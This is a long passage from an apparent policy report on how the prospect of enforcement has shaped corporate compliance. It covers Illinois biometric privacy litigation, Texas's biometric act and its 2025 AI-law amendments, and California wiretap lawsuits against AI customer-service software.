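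Only someone "aggrieved" by a violation can claim the statutory damages, which are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act does not define "aggrieved," so lawyers argued over its meaning for a decade.

Legislators explained their reasons in the act itself. National companies had chosen Chicago and other places in Illinois to test payment by fingerprint at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. People can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint, and the technology's ramifications were "not fully known". Legislators were regulating pilot projects at a time when most employers had no reason to think about fingerprint scanners.

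### The quiet years

Maatman, Ahlering and Karasik (2019), then lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends employers, found that nobody filed a class action under the act until 2015. By the end of 2016 there had been only 15.

The law may have gone unused for several reasons. Fingerprint clocks became cheap and common only gradually. People also had trouble noticing violations, because companies had not given them the notice that would have told them about the scan. Lawyers could not be sure that a client who had lost no money counted as "aggrieved", and nobody had yet shown that such cases were profitable. According to Legal Dive, few suits were filed until around 2017, when a plaintiffs' law firm started bringing them.

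The longest published count comes from Duane Morris, another defence firm, which Maatman later joined. The figures below come from Maatman and Riley's *The Landscape Of Privacy Class Actions Continued To Shift* for most years, and from Legal Newsline for 2017 and 2019.

| Year | Lawsuits under the act |
|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | about 2 a year on average |
| 2017 | 57 |
| 2019 | 321 |
| 2022 | 362 |
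| 2023 | 417 |
| 2024 | 427 |
| 2025 | 150 |

Counts of federal cases alone are much lower but rise just as steeply. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 federal cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020.

It is harder to say how many companies obeyed the act before the wave of lawsuits. The lawsuits provide some evidence, but the sample is skewed because people sue companies that they think broke the law. Six Flags, an amusement-park company, was scanning the fingerprints of season-pass holders by 2014. According to the complaint against it, it gave no written notice, collected no signatures and had no public policy on keeping the data. Latrina Cothron, who managed a White Castle restaurant, alleged that the hamburger chain did not ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. Lawyers later found defendants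 quickly, which suggests that such lapses were common but doesn't show what share of companies had them.

If so, the deterrence model does not easily explain it. A notice and a signature cost an employer almost nothing per worker, so even a very small chance of a lawsuit should have justified them. Many employers had probably never heard of the act. The prospect of enforcement can only influence a company that knows about the law, and a large AI developer with a policy staff is much more likely to know than a warehouse that has bought a new time clock.

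### A thumbprint at an amusement park

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach visited a Six Flags park on a school trip. His mother had bought him a season pass online, and he had to scan his thumb to collect it. When she asked for the paperwork, he told her that the park did "it all by fingerprint now". She sued on his behalf but did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeals court's ruling that a person who alleged only a "technical violation" was not aggrieved. It held that the act gives people a right to control their biometric data, and that a company violates that right when it skips the notice or the release, so a person needs no further injury to be aggrieved.

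Before the ruling, a company might reasonably have thought it owed nothing unless its database leaked. Afterwards, it owed at least $1,000 to everyone it had scanned without a release, provided they sued in time. Maatman and colleagues counted 151 new class actions in the 148 days after the decision, about one a day. The court's interpretation of one undefined word had turned a rarely enforced statute into a privacy law that companies feared, with no amendment to the act and no new officials in office.

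Six Flags eventually settled for $36 million, according to IMA, an insurance broker.

### The railway verdict

The first case to reach a jury verdict involved the railway company BNSF, which required truck drivers to register their fingerprints to open the gates at its yards. In October 2022 a federal jury found that BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each person it had registered, and that it owed the higher rate. The damages were

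45,600 × $5,000 = $228 million

At the rate for negligence, the total would have been $45.6 million, so the jury's view of BNSF's state of mind added about $182 million. Companies that know about the act therefore have a strong reason to comply with it, because if they ignore it, they will find it hard to claim later that they were merely careless.

The judge later vacated the award, and Fensom and colleagues report that BNSF settled for $75 million in 2024, about a third of the original verdict. Divided among the same 45,600 people, that is about $1,645 each before lawyers' fees, still more than the $1,000 in damages the law sets for a negligent violation.

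### Counting years and counting scans

In February 2023, two more Illinois Supreme Court rulings changed how much a company could owe. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the court set the limitations period at five years, not the one year defendants had argued for. Two weeks later, in *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held that a new claim arises every time a company scans someone without consent. White Castle had argued that only the first scan counted. Cothron, a White Castle employee, had been scanning her finger for years to see her pay stubs and use the restaurant's computers, so her lawsuit would have been too late under that rule.

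A hypothetical employer illustrates how the rulings affected accumulated liability. It has 200 workers who clock in and out by fingerprint 220 days a year. Each year, 100 of them leave and are replaced. The employer has done this for well over five years without collecting releases, and a court finds it negligent.

| Rule | Claims still in time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first scan counts, one-year limit | 100 people | $100,000 |
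| Only the first scan counts, five-year limit (*Tims*) | 500 people | $500,000 |
| Every scan counts, five-year limit (*Cothron*) | 440,000 scans | $440 million |
| Every scan restarts the clock, but each person recovers once (2024 amendment) | 700 people | $700,000 |

*Tims* multiplies the exposure by five, and *Cothron* multiplies it by another 880. No court would have ordered a 200-person business to pay $440 million. In *Cothron*, White Castle warned that damages for its 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, about $1.8 million each. The court answered that judges could award less and that nothing in the act suggested legislators wanted to destroy businesses, but it left fixing the problem to the legislature. A company negotiating a settlement therefore had to consider what fraction of an enormous total a judge might find reasonable.

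Plaintiffs' lawyers also responded to the *Cothron* ruling. Duane Morris (2024) counted about 61 lawsuits from the start of 2023 until the ruling, and 150 in an equal period after it.

### The legislature steps in

The legislature responded with the August 2024 amendment, which limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans and one for repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also lets people sign releases electronically, but it did not change the duties the law imposes.

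The amendment also did not specify whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. Reginald Clay, a truck driver who said that the Union Pacific railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times, could receive $5,000 if it applied to his case and $7.5 million if it did not. Elaine Bucklo, a federal judge in Chicago, ruled in November 2024 that the amendment applied to older cases. She reversed her position in March 2025, by which time two of her colleagues had ruled that it did not. Several state courts also limited the amendment to new cases, according to Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*.

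The federal appeals court for the region reversed the trial judges in April 2026. In the Seventh Circuit's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026), it reasoned that Illinois applies changes in remedies to pending cases, and that legislators had edited only the section on damages. The plaintiffs argued that turning thousands of violations into one was a change of substance. The court replied that *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, which matters for the limitations period, and not how many times a person gets paid. So a worker hired ten years ago who still scans a finger every morning can sue today, but can collect only once. (That is why the last row of the example comes out higher than the second.)

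The question isn't fully resolved, because a federal court can only predict how the Illinois Supreme Court would read Illinois law. Lawyers still expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

This history suggests that accumulated liability may not be enough to make companies take a dormant law seriously. The liability did build up, but it grew so large that legislators cancelled most of it, even for companies that had already been sued. An employer that had ignored the act for fifteen years ended up owing far less than it would have under *Cothron*. A lawyer advising another company could reasonably conclude that nobody will ever collect a liability large enough to ruin it.

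But for companies with millions of users, the amendment changes much less. Apple faces a class action over the faceprints that the iPhone's Photos app creates to group pictures of the same person. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) put the potential damages at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. According to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026), a judge refused to end the case on September 30, 2026, and held that encrypted data in the cloud still count as Apple's under the act. But one of the three groups of plaintiffs lost its class status, which may reduce the total.

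The amendment also does not expressly limit what people can recover when a company has no retention policy or fails to protect the data (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026, *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*). Even under the amendment, a company that scans both faces and fingerprints may owe damages for each.

### Why the filings fell

New lawsuits fell 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. Settlements under the act also fell, from more than $206 million to $136.6 million, according to Duane Morris data reported in Legal Newsline (2026). Maatman and Riley think plaintiffs' lawyers moved to statutes that now pay better, such as California's wiretap law.

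The amendment may not fully explain the drop in lawsuits. Lawyers told Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) that other factors were also slowing them. Federal filings were falling even before the amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low* (2024) counted 13 in the first three months of 2024, compared with a quarterly average of 22 in 2023. But the combined state and federal total rose slightly over 2024 as a whole, so some of the early federal decline may only reflect cases staying in state court.

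Better compliance may also have reduced filings, since a worker who signed a release on her first day has little to sue over. But the timing counts against it as the main explanation. Filings fell suddenly, so employers would all have had to fix their paperwork at about the same time. Even then, the five-year limitations period would have kept lawsuits over older scans coming for years. A sudden drop in the value of each case fits the timing much better.

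### What employers changed

For most employers, complying meant collecting signatures. In June 2019, Maatman and colleagues wrote that the lawsuits had made compliance with the act "a top priority for many employers", though they were advertising a legal practice that sells such compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Employees Fought for Biometric Privacy From AI in 2023* (2024), however, concluded that businesses were quick to adopt AI for monitoring staff but slow to add the privacy measures that the law requires.

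That second conclusion rests on the number of lawsuits, which doesn't reliably show what employers were doing when they were sued. A worker could sue in 2023 over a scan from 2018, even if the employer had collected releases from everyone since 2019. Universal Intermodal, a trucking company, may be a similar example. A federal judge approved a class action against it although some class members might have signed consent forms, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

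White Castle's change is easier to date than other employers'. If Cothron's account is right, the company started asking for consent in 2018, the same year she sued it and after workers and customers had sued dozens of other companies. This looks like general deterrence, delayed ten years while there were no lawsuits against other companies to learn from. But it is only one example, and the account comes from the plaintiff.

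Changes by time clock makers could matter more than changes by individual employers. Kronos, which sells time clocks, paid $15.3 million in 2022 to workers who had used its clocks at their jobs in Illinois. Other suppliers have faced similar claims. Of the 240 federal cases that Fensom and colleagues classed under manufacturing, 100 involved makers of computer equipment, mostly suppliers of biometric technology. A supplier that programs its clocks to ask for consent can fix the problem for thousands of employers at once, including those that have never read the act. Employers have reason to demand such clocks, and Duffy and colleagues advise them to write responsibility under the act into their contracts with suppliers.

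The act mostly demands paperwork, so collecting signatures is more than symbolic compliance, even though the employer goes on fingerprinting as before. A worker who reads the notice learns that the company has her fingerprint and how long it plans to keep it. Deletion is a better test of whether employers have changed more than their paperwork. Duffy and colleagues tell employers to check that they delete the data on schedule, including from backups and suppliers' systems, which suggests that some don't. Few outsiders would find out if an employer kept the data. Their advice also includes dropping fingerprint or face scans that bring little benefit, which would be a real change in practice.

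The publicity didn't stop companies from launching new products that scanned faces. During the pandemic, universities adopted software that watches students' faces in online exams, and federal lawsuits over it rose from one in 2020 to eight in 2021. Cosmetics and eyewear shops added "virtual try-on" tools. The companies behind these products may not have been defying the act. Some say their software only detects that a face is present and does not identify anyone, and judges have not settled whether that puts it outside the law. Riley's *Privacy Class Actions Continue To Proliferate As Plaintiffs Search For Winning Theories* reports that in 2024 one judge let a case against e.l.f. Cosmetics go ahead, while another dismissed a case against X over software that checks photos for nudity. Still, anyone launching a face-scanning product in 2021 could have asked users to tick a consent box first,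 at far less cost than a lawsuit. Some larger technology companies avoided the question by withholding such features from Illinois.

### Facebook closes its face-recognition system

For years, Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature used face recognition to suggest the names of people in users' photos. Users in Illinois sued in 2015, in the first wave of class actions under the act. Facebook fought the case until 2020, when it agreed to pay $650 million to settle. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

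Facebook closed its face recognition system six years after users sued and more than a year after it agreed to settle. The lawsuit was probably one of several reasons. The settlement surely made face recognition look less attractive, but Facebook could have satisfied the Illinois law by collecting written releases from users there or switching the feature off in that state. Instead, it closed the system worldwide, citing public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules from regulators.

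A later case makes the settlement look even more like a payment to end uncertainty. A man who had never used Facebook sued its parent company, Meta, because friends had uploaded photos of him. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding, as Riley explains, that the string of numbers Facebook computed from his face could not identify him and so fell outside the act. The case shows how much a company may pay, or change, because of a law whose reach nobody knows yet, though it doesn't show that Facebook would have beaten its own users in court, since their position was different. Of everything in the Illinois record, this uncertainty is closest to the position of AI developers under new statutes, except that Facebook's users could sue on their own, without waiting for a public official to act.

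### Clearview AI and the limits of a large debt

Clearview AI collected billions of photos from websites and social media, computed faceprints from them, and sold a search engine that identifies strangers. It built this business while the Facebook case was in the courts and the number of other lawsuits was climbing. Clearview had as much reason as any company to learn from those lawsuits, because its product depended on collecting faceprints without consent. It had no practical way to ask everyone in the photos for a release, so complying would have meant excluding Illinois residents or not building the product.

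Clearview changed course only after people in Illinois sued it. In May 2020, with class actions pending, it told a court that it was cancelling the accounts of private companies and of all customers in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union filed its own case later that month. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database, and agreed not to sell access to state and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The act exempts government contractors, so the plaintiffs may have won more on this last point than a judge would have given them.

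Clearview kept its main business, selling to police elsewhere in the country. A separate settlement in 2025 gave the class a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $51.75 million at the time, according to Privacy World's *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025). Class members, whose lawsuit challenged Clearview's business, now profit if the company does well.

Facebook could afford to pay $650 million, but Clearview mostly stood to lose future business, and the threat of losing customers and markets plainly changed its conduct.

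### Punishing paperwork, or the only thing that worked

Business groups have disliked the lawsuits from the start, and the US and Illinois Chambers of Commerce asked to file a brief supporting Union Pacific in the *Clay* case. Critics object that the act punishes technical faults. An employer can owe a large sum because a form is missing, even if its fingerprint clock never leaked any data and its workers must have known they were scanning a finger. Critics also say that most of the benefit goes to lawyers. Legal Newsline cites an estimate by the Chamber of Progress, a group that lobbies for technology companies, that plaintiffs' lawyers earned an average of $11.5 million in fees from class actions under the act. Maatman and Riley describe privacy litigation in general as a business model that relies on "cookie-cutter complaints".

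Defenders reply that the missing form is itself the harm. Rosenbach's mother could not object to the scan of her son's thumb because nobody told her about it until afterwards. Nobody can replace a fingerprint, so a law that made people wait for a theft before suing would come too late to help them. A lawyer who had represented several privacy groups in the case wrote for Public Citizen that the *Rosenbach* decision was "a clear win for consumer privacy". Defenders can also point out that the act assigns no agency to enforce it. According to the Seventh Circuit, the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the act relies on the prospect of large damages to make companies comply.

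The order of events favours the defenders. White Castle, Facebook and Clearview all changed their practices after people had begun to sue, and Facebook and Clearview did so only after people had sued them directly. There is little evidence that the act by itself changed much in its first seven years, although court records would not show a company that obeyed from the beginning. This is discouraging for the implicit deterrence that Thornton and colleagues found among American polluters. Illinois employers in 2010 had no comparable history of privacy enforcement.

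The critics have a stronger case on the amounts. A release costs so little that a much smaller penalty would have made an informed employer collect one, and the act's purpose did not require a threat of $17 billion. But legal fees are the only funding for enforcing the act. No lawyer will spend years on a claim worth $1,000, so damages have to be large enough to make a whole class worth representing.

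The amendment has lowered those sums, but its effect will probably depend on the size of the company. At the rate for negligence, a class of 200 workers can recover at most $200,000 for missing releases, and a contested case could easily cost their lawyers more than their share. A class the size of BNSF's could still recover $45.6 million. Small employers in Illinois may again face few lawsuits, while large employers and popular apps remain as exposed as they were at the time of the first jury verdicts.

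## Texas's biometric law: thirteen years without a case, then two very large settlements

Texas protects much the same data as Illinois, but only the state's attorney general can sue, and the first suit came in February 2022. By May 2025, Meta and Google had agreed to pay the state a combined total of nearly $2.8 billion. Before 2022, companies that scanned faces in Texas faced only the possibility of a future suit, so their behavior in those years is a fairly direct test of how anticipated enforcement affects companies.

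### One enforcer and a $25,000 penalty

Under the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, a company must inform people and obtain their consent before it captures their biometric data for a commercial purpose. Unlike the Illinois law, the act does not require a signed release. The current text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, also limits when a company may sell or share the data and requires it to destroy the data within a year after the purpose for collecting them ends. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, five times the Illinois maximum.

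Only the Texas Attorney General can enforce the state's biometric law, according to the office's public summary, *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue for the same penalty, but it did not become law.

Texas's biometric law went unused for about twenty years, under three attorneys general. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect in September 2001, and legislators moved it to its present place in the code in 2009 with the same consent rule, penalty and enforcer. Lawyers usually date the law to 2009, which gives thirteen years without a case.

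Businesses do not seem to have been worried about the bill at first. The House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001) lists one witness for the bill, from the computer maker Compaq, and none against. Supporters thought people might use biometrics at cash machines within a few years, and warned that a company could easily record someone's face geometry without their knowledge. The only objections in the analysis are that the bill did too little to protect privacy.

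### The cases against Meta and Google

Ken Paxton, the attorney general, sued Meta on February 14, 2022 over Facebook's face recognition. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook’s parent company* (2022), he said that the penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The lawsuit put the number of Texans on Facebook at about 20.5 million. At one violation each, the maximum would be

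20.5 million × $25,000 = $512.5 billion

The suit came too late to stop the practice, because Facebook had shut down its face-recognition system three months earlier. Meta said the claims had no merit, and Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?* reports that the company also argued that the act was unconstitutional. Meta refused to settle for more than two years. *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data* (Torralva, 2024) reports that the two sides reached a deal in principle just over a week before the trial was due to start. The state announced the $1.4 billion settlement in July 2024. That is about $68 per Texan user, or roughly 0.3% of the theoretical maximum.

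Paxton sued Google under the act in October 2022 over features that included face grouping in Google Photos and face recognition on Nest, its line of home cameras and displays. The state alleged that Nest cameras scanned any Texan who came into view, including people who had never used a Google product. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Google for compiling Texans’ biometric data* (2022) quotes Google's reply that only the account holder could see the photo groups and that the face and voice matching on its home display was off by default.

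In May 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion. The deal also settled a second lawsuit, brought under Texas's deceptive trade practices law, over location tracking and private browsing, so only part of the sum was for the claims about face and voice data. The parties signed the final agreement that October, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

Google had won court rulings in both cases earlier in the year, as Bloomberg Government's *Google to pay Texas $1.4B to end privacy cases* (2025) notes. Like Facebook in Illinois, it may have paid mainly to end the uncertainty. Because both companies settled, no jury decided whether a company commits one violation per person or one per photo, so a company that scans faces in Texas still can't calculate what it might owe.

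### Why 2022

Enforcement of the act began without a change of attorney general. Paxton had held the office since 2015 and brought no cases under the act for his first seven years.

One change was that private law firms took on more of the work. A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that through 2019 Paxton had hired outside lawyers only nine times, always free or by the hour. In September 2020 seven of his senior advisers reported him to the FBI over suspected corruption. (The state senate later acquitted him, and the federal investigation led to no charges.) All seven soon quit or lost their jobs, including the lawyer who was to lead the state's first case against Google, on advertising. That December Paxton signed contracts with private firms for the Google case, and he continued to hire firms for later cases.

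Most of these firms worked for a contingent fee, so they were paid only if the state won or settled. They then received either a percentage of the money or four times their hourly bill, whichever was less. In the Meta case, Keller Postman's percentage was 11%, which would have been $154 million, but the hourly formula gave a lower figure, and the firm billed $97 million including expenses. Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024) reports that the firm spent about 28,000 hours on the case. Some of that time went into developing new approaches, which Keller Postman says it needed because Texas had never tried to enforce the act.

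Paxton says that his office could not otherwise match the resources of the largest companies. Critics point out that it has more than 700 attorneys, and that the antitrust and consumer protection divisions kept more than 80 staff throughout. These contracts make attorney-general-only enforcement more like a private right of action, because in both a private firm pays for the case and takes a share of the proceeds. The attorney general still has to agree to sue, but the office's small budget no longer protects a rich defendant. It may protect a small company even more than before, since no firm working for a percentage would want the case.

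The arrangement may also affect a settlement's terms. Darren McCarty, the lawyer who was to have led the Google case, told the reporters that private firms have a reason to focus on the money and neglect terms that would protect residents. Google's spokesman said the Texas settlement would place no new restrictions on its practices. A group of 40 states settled with Google over location tracking for far less, $392 million, but also obtained new disclosures to users and a yearly compliance report. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025), Google said the Texas claims concerned policies it had "long since changed". If that's true, there may have been little left to restrict.

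Illinois had also shown that biometric claims could bring in very large sums. Facebook had settled there for $650 million over the same features that Paxton's suit concerned. Six weeks after Texas sued, Winston & Strawn's *Texas AG* (2022) advised clients that, after the Illinois settlements, they should also obey "seemingly dormant" biometric laws in other states.

Paxton may have timed the suit for political reasons. He filed it on the first day of early voting in a contested primary and announced it in a town that one of his challengers represented in Congress. He denied that the challenger had anything to do with it and said his office had planned the case for a long time.

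In 2015, a company estimating its chance of being sued could have foreseen some of this, such as a large Illinois settlement making a Texas suit more attractive, but it could hardly have predicted that a corruption scandal would help bring private law firms into the attorney general's office.

### Features that stop at the state line

Companies sometimes turn off a feature in one state and leave it on in a neighboring state. These decisions show which laws the companies' lawyers took seriously at the time.

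| Feature | When | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's art-portrait matching | 2018 | Withheld | Withheld | Apparently available |
| Face detection on Nest cameras | 2018 onwards | Withheld | Not on Google's list of exclusions | Not on Google's list of exclusions |
| Meta's camera effects | May 2022 | Withheld | Withheld for about a week, then opt-in | Not among the states Meta named |
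| Editing by request in Google Photos | 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Not among the states Google named |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | From December 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Amazon would not say |

The first row is the best evidence that the Texas act had some effect before anyone enforced it. In 2018, four years before the first Texas case, millions of people were using a Google app that compared their selfies with portraits in museums. Users in Illinois and Texas could not make the comparison, and Google wouldn't explain why, according to CBS News' *Not everyone can snap a selfie*. Gizmodo reported that a lawyer whose firm was suing Facebook in Illinois thought Google was being "overly cautious" there.

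But Google's lawyers may have been thinking mainly about Illinois. The Texas and Illinois laws cover nearly the same list of identifiers, and many lawsuits had been filed under the Illinois law. A lawyer who had already decided to keep a free novelty out of Illinois would have had little reason to defend it in Texas, and blocking a second state takes little extra work.

In 2018 Google withheld face detection on its Nest cameras only in Illinois, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation. If it had treated Texas like Illinois, it would have withheld the feature in both states. If it had feared the Texas attorney general, the cameras should have worried it far more than the art app, because a person taking a selfie can tap a consent button but a postman walking up to a door cannot. Google's help page, *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*, still names only Illinois, where it says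 the company disabled the feature "as a precaution". Most likely, Google gave up a feature in Texas when it had little to lose, and kept one that helped to sell cameras. Those cameras later became part of the state's lawsuit.

Facebook's record gives less support to the idea that companies change their behavior because they anticipate enforcement. According to the state's complaint, the company had collected Texans' face data for over a decade. For the last six of those years, it was well aware of biometric law because of the Illinois class action. Texas's penalty per violation was also several times higher than Illinois's. Yet Facebook did not switch off its face recognition system in Texas until it shut the system down everywhere.

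This was not necessarily a miscalculation. Spread over ten years, the settlement cost Meta less than $7 per Texan user per year. Facebook may have thought that a reasonable price for a feature that kept people tagging their friends, or it may not have considered Texas at all.

Before 2022, the act seems to have kept a portrait app out of Texas, but the tagging system, the photo groups and the doorbell cameras all went ahead. The largest companies, which had the best legal advice, mostly carried on despite the act. There may be other products that companies withheld, but such decisions rarely make the news.

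### After the first lawsuit

In May 2022, three months after Texas sued, Meta switched off camera effects such as cartoon dog ears for users in Texas and Illinois. Meta said that the effects did not use face recognition and that neither state's law covered them. The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022) quotes the company as saying it wanted to "prevent meritless and distracting litigation". Meta had left the effects on in Illinois despite a class action there, and switched them off only after Texas sued as well. Another possible trigger is Clearview AI's settlement of its Illinois case, which happened the day before Meta switched off the effects, according to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022).

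The effects were back in Texas about a week later. CBS News' *Instagram filters back in Texas, but users must opt in* describes a new message in which Meta asked users for permission to locate their face, eyes and hands, and told them that the technology would not identify them. The message roughly meets the act's requirement of notice followed by consent, whether or not the act covered the effects, and Meta could have added it at any time in the previous decade.

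Such a message would not have worked for Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbell cameras, because its Familiar Faces feature has to scan everyone who approaches in order to tell the owner who is at the door. Amazon told reporters in 2025 that it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon. EFF, a digital-rights group, describes these as the places that enforce biometric privacy most actively. In *Friendly Faces*, a thread on the camera maker Wyze's forum, a customer reports that the company blocked its own version in the same three places and in Quebec.

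Amazon hadn't paid Texas anything. If it was reacting to the Google case, which concerned a very similar product, this is strong general deterrence, because Amazon gave up the feature entirely in a state of some 30 million people. Google, which did pay, does not list Texas among the places where its Nest cameras lack face detection. The effect on Google may have been greater in its photo service. 9to5Google reports that face grouping is unavailable in Texas and Illinois, and that this is probably why Google also doesn't offer a tool there for editing photos by typing or speaking a request. Google confirmed to reporters that the tool is unavailable in both states but, according to Android Authority, did not say why.

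### What Washington adds

Washington passed a biometric privacy law in 2017. Like the Texas act, it gives individuals no right to sue, and EFF says the state has never enforced it. Hyperallergic's *Why Google’s Art Selfie App Doesn’t Work in Texas and Illinois* found that the app's portrait feature seemed to work in Washington in 2018, when neither Texas nor Washington had brought a case. The feature may have been legal in Washington, because the state's definition of a biometric identifier leaves out data generated from photographs and video. The contrast with Texas therefore doesn't show that the $25,000 penalty there made the difference.

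The comparison is more useful for 2025, because by then Washington had a second, stronger law, passed in 2023, that lets people sue for themselves. If companies mainly feared private lawsuits, Amazon would have excluded Washington from Ring's feature before Texas, but its announced exclusions included Texas and not Washington. When EFF (2025) asked about Washington, and about some 16 states that require companies to obtain consent before processing sensitive data, Amazon answered only that it expects customers to follow the law and that the app reminds them to do so.

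One company's list is thin evidence, but it suggests that lawyers fear a record of billion-dollar payments more than a right to sue that has not yet produced any. It also gives some support to the theory that lawyers treat Texas like Illinois, although before 2022 they did so only when it was convenient. Since Texas sued Meta that year, the two states have usually appeared on the list together, and Texas now belongs there in its own right.

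### The 2025 AI law

In June 2025, less than a year after the Meta settlement, Texas adopted a general AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Among other things, it bars state and local government from using AI for "social scoring" and requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also amended the biometric act, mostly in companies' favour, effective January 1, 2026.

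The biggest change exempts biometric data that a company uses to train or offer an AI system, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A company can train an image generator on Texans' faces without asking them, but still needs consent to sell a service that recognises those people in the street. If it later puts faces collected for training to another commercial use that isn't exempt, the act's penalties and its rules on storage, disclosure and destruction apply.

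A separate exemption covers AI systems for preventing or investigating fraud, security incidents, harassment and other illegal activity. The Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025) welcomed the changes and said Texas had passed the original act when the technology was not widely understood.

One amendment favours the public by barring companies from treating people's online photos as consent to face scanning, unless those people posted the photos themselves. This would matter to a business like Clearview's. According to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, any breach of the biometric act also breaches the AI law. The law firm FBT Gibbons puts fines under the AI law at $2,000 to $200,000.

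At least one company acted before the amendments took effect. Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, announced in *Facial Recognition-Based Technology Now Available in Texas* (2025) that customers in the state could turn on face recognition from August 19, 2025. It gave no reason. If the new law was the reason, Verkada took a risk for more than four months, because the old rules still applied and the attorney general could have sued over any scan made without consent. It presumably judged that he would not enforce a rule the legislature had just voted to relax. Expectations about enforcement can evidently make a company less cautious before the law changes, as well as more cautious. When Amazon launched Ring's feature, Fox News reported that Texans still could not use it. Amazon was more careful, or had less to gain from the exemption, since recognising a friend at the door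 is not obviously a security purpose.

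## Private lawsuits against AI products: old wiretap laws and California's chatbot law

In Texas, companies had to guess what one official would do, but in California anyone whose conversation a company intercepts can sue under a 1967 wiretap law. Lawyers have been using that law against AI products since 2023. In January 2026, the state also gave people a right to sue under a law written for AI companion chatbots. The wiretap law is vague about software and very expensive to break, while the chatbot law is specific and has much lower fixed damages.

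### From telephone taps to web pages

The California Invasion of Privacy Act was written when eavesdropping meant tapped telephones and hidden microphones. Section 631 bans intercepting a communication in transit without consent. Section 632 bans recording a confidential conversation unless all participants agree. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) points out that section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones even if they are not confidential. Statutory damages are $5,000 per violation.

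Suppose an AI assistant answers 200 calls a day from Californians without proper consent, and a court treats each call as one violation. After a year the exposure is

200 × 365 × $5,000 = $365 million

The limitations period is generally one year, so the accumulated liability stops growing at that point.

Lawyers first extended the law from telephones to websites. They argued that when a site lets another company's software record what visitors do, that company is in effect tapping the line. Some relied instead on the act's ban on unauthorised "pen registers", devices that log the numbers a telephone dials. In *Shah v. Fandom*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a claim that trackers on a video-game site were pen registers because they sent visitors' IP addresses to other companies.

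Many companies settle such claims early. *California Businesses Face Surge in Website Tracking Lawsuits* (2026) reports that lawyers' demand letters often ask for sums starting at about $15,000, which can easily be less than the cost of fighting the case. It also reports that many of the businesses never realised the tracking tools were running on their sites. As with Illinois employers and their fingerprint clocks, the law could not have deterred a company that did not know it was taking a risk.

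### Ambriz v. Google

The case that opened AI products to these lawsuits concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which businesses use to handle customer calls. A "virtual agent" talks to the caller first. If a human takes over, the software allegedly keeps listening, transcribes the conversation and suggests replies. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued Google in October 2023. The judge dismissed his first complaint in June 2024, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), but Ambriz amended it and other callers joined him.

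Under section 631, a company is not liable for wiretapping its own conversation, so the case depended on whether Google was a third party to the conversation or just part of Verizon's equipment. Google argued that it only supplied a software tool to its business clients. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument at that stage of the case. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* explains her reasoning.

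Judges disagree about when a vendor counts as a third party. Some apply an "extension test", under which a vendor is a third party only if it actually used the conversation for its own purposes. Otherwise it is an extension of its client, like a tape recorder. Other judges ask only whether the vendor is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its models. Lin chose the capability test, following an earlier website case, *Javier v. Assurance IQ*. The callers had alleged that Google had this capability, so their claims could proceed.

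There is a reasonable argument for each test. Section 631 bans learning the contents of a communication and, separately, using them, so a court that always requires use makes the first ban redundant. But nearly every company that stores its clients' data could use that data for something, so the capability test, taken literally, could count most cloud software companies as eavesdroppers.

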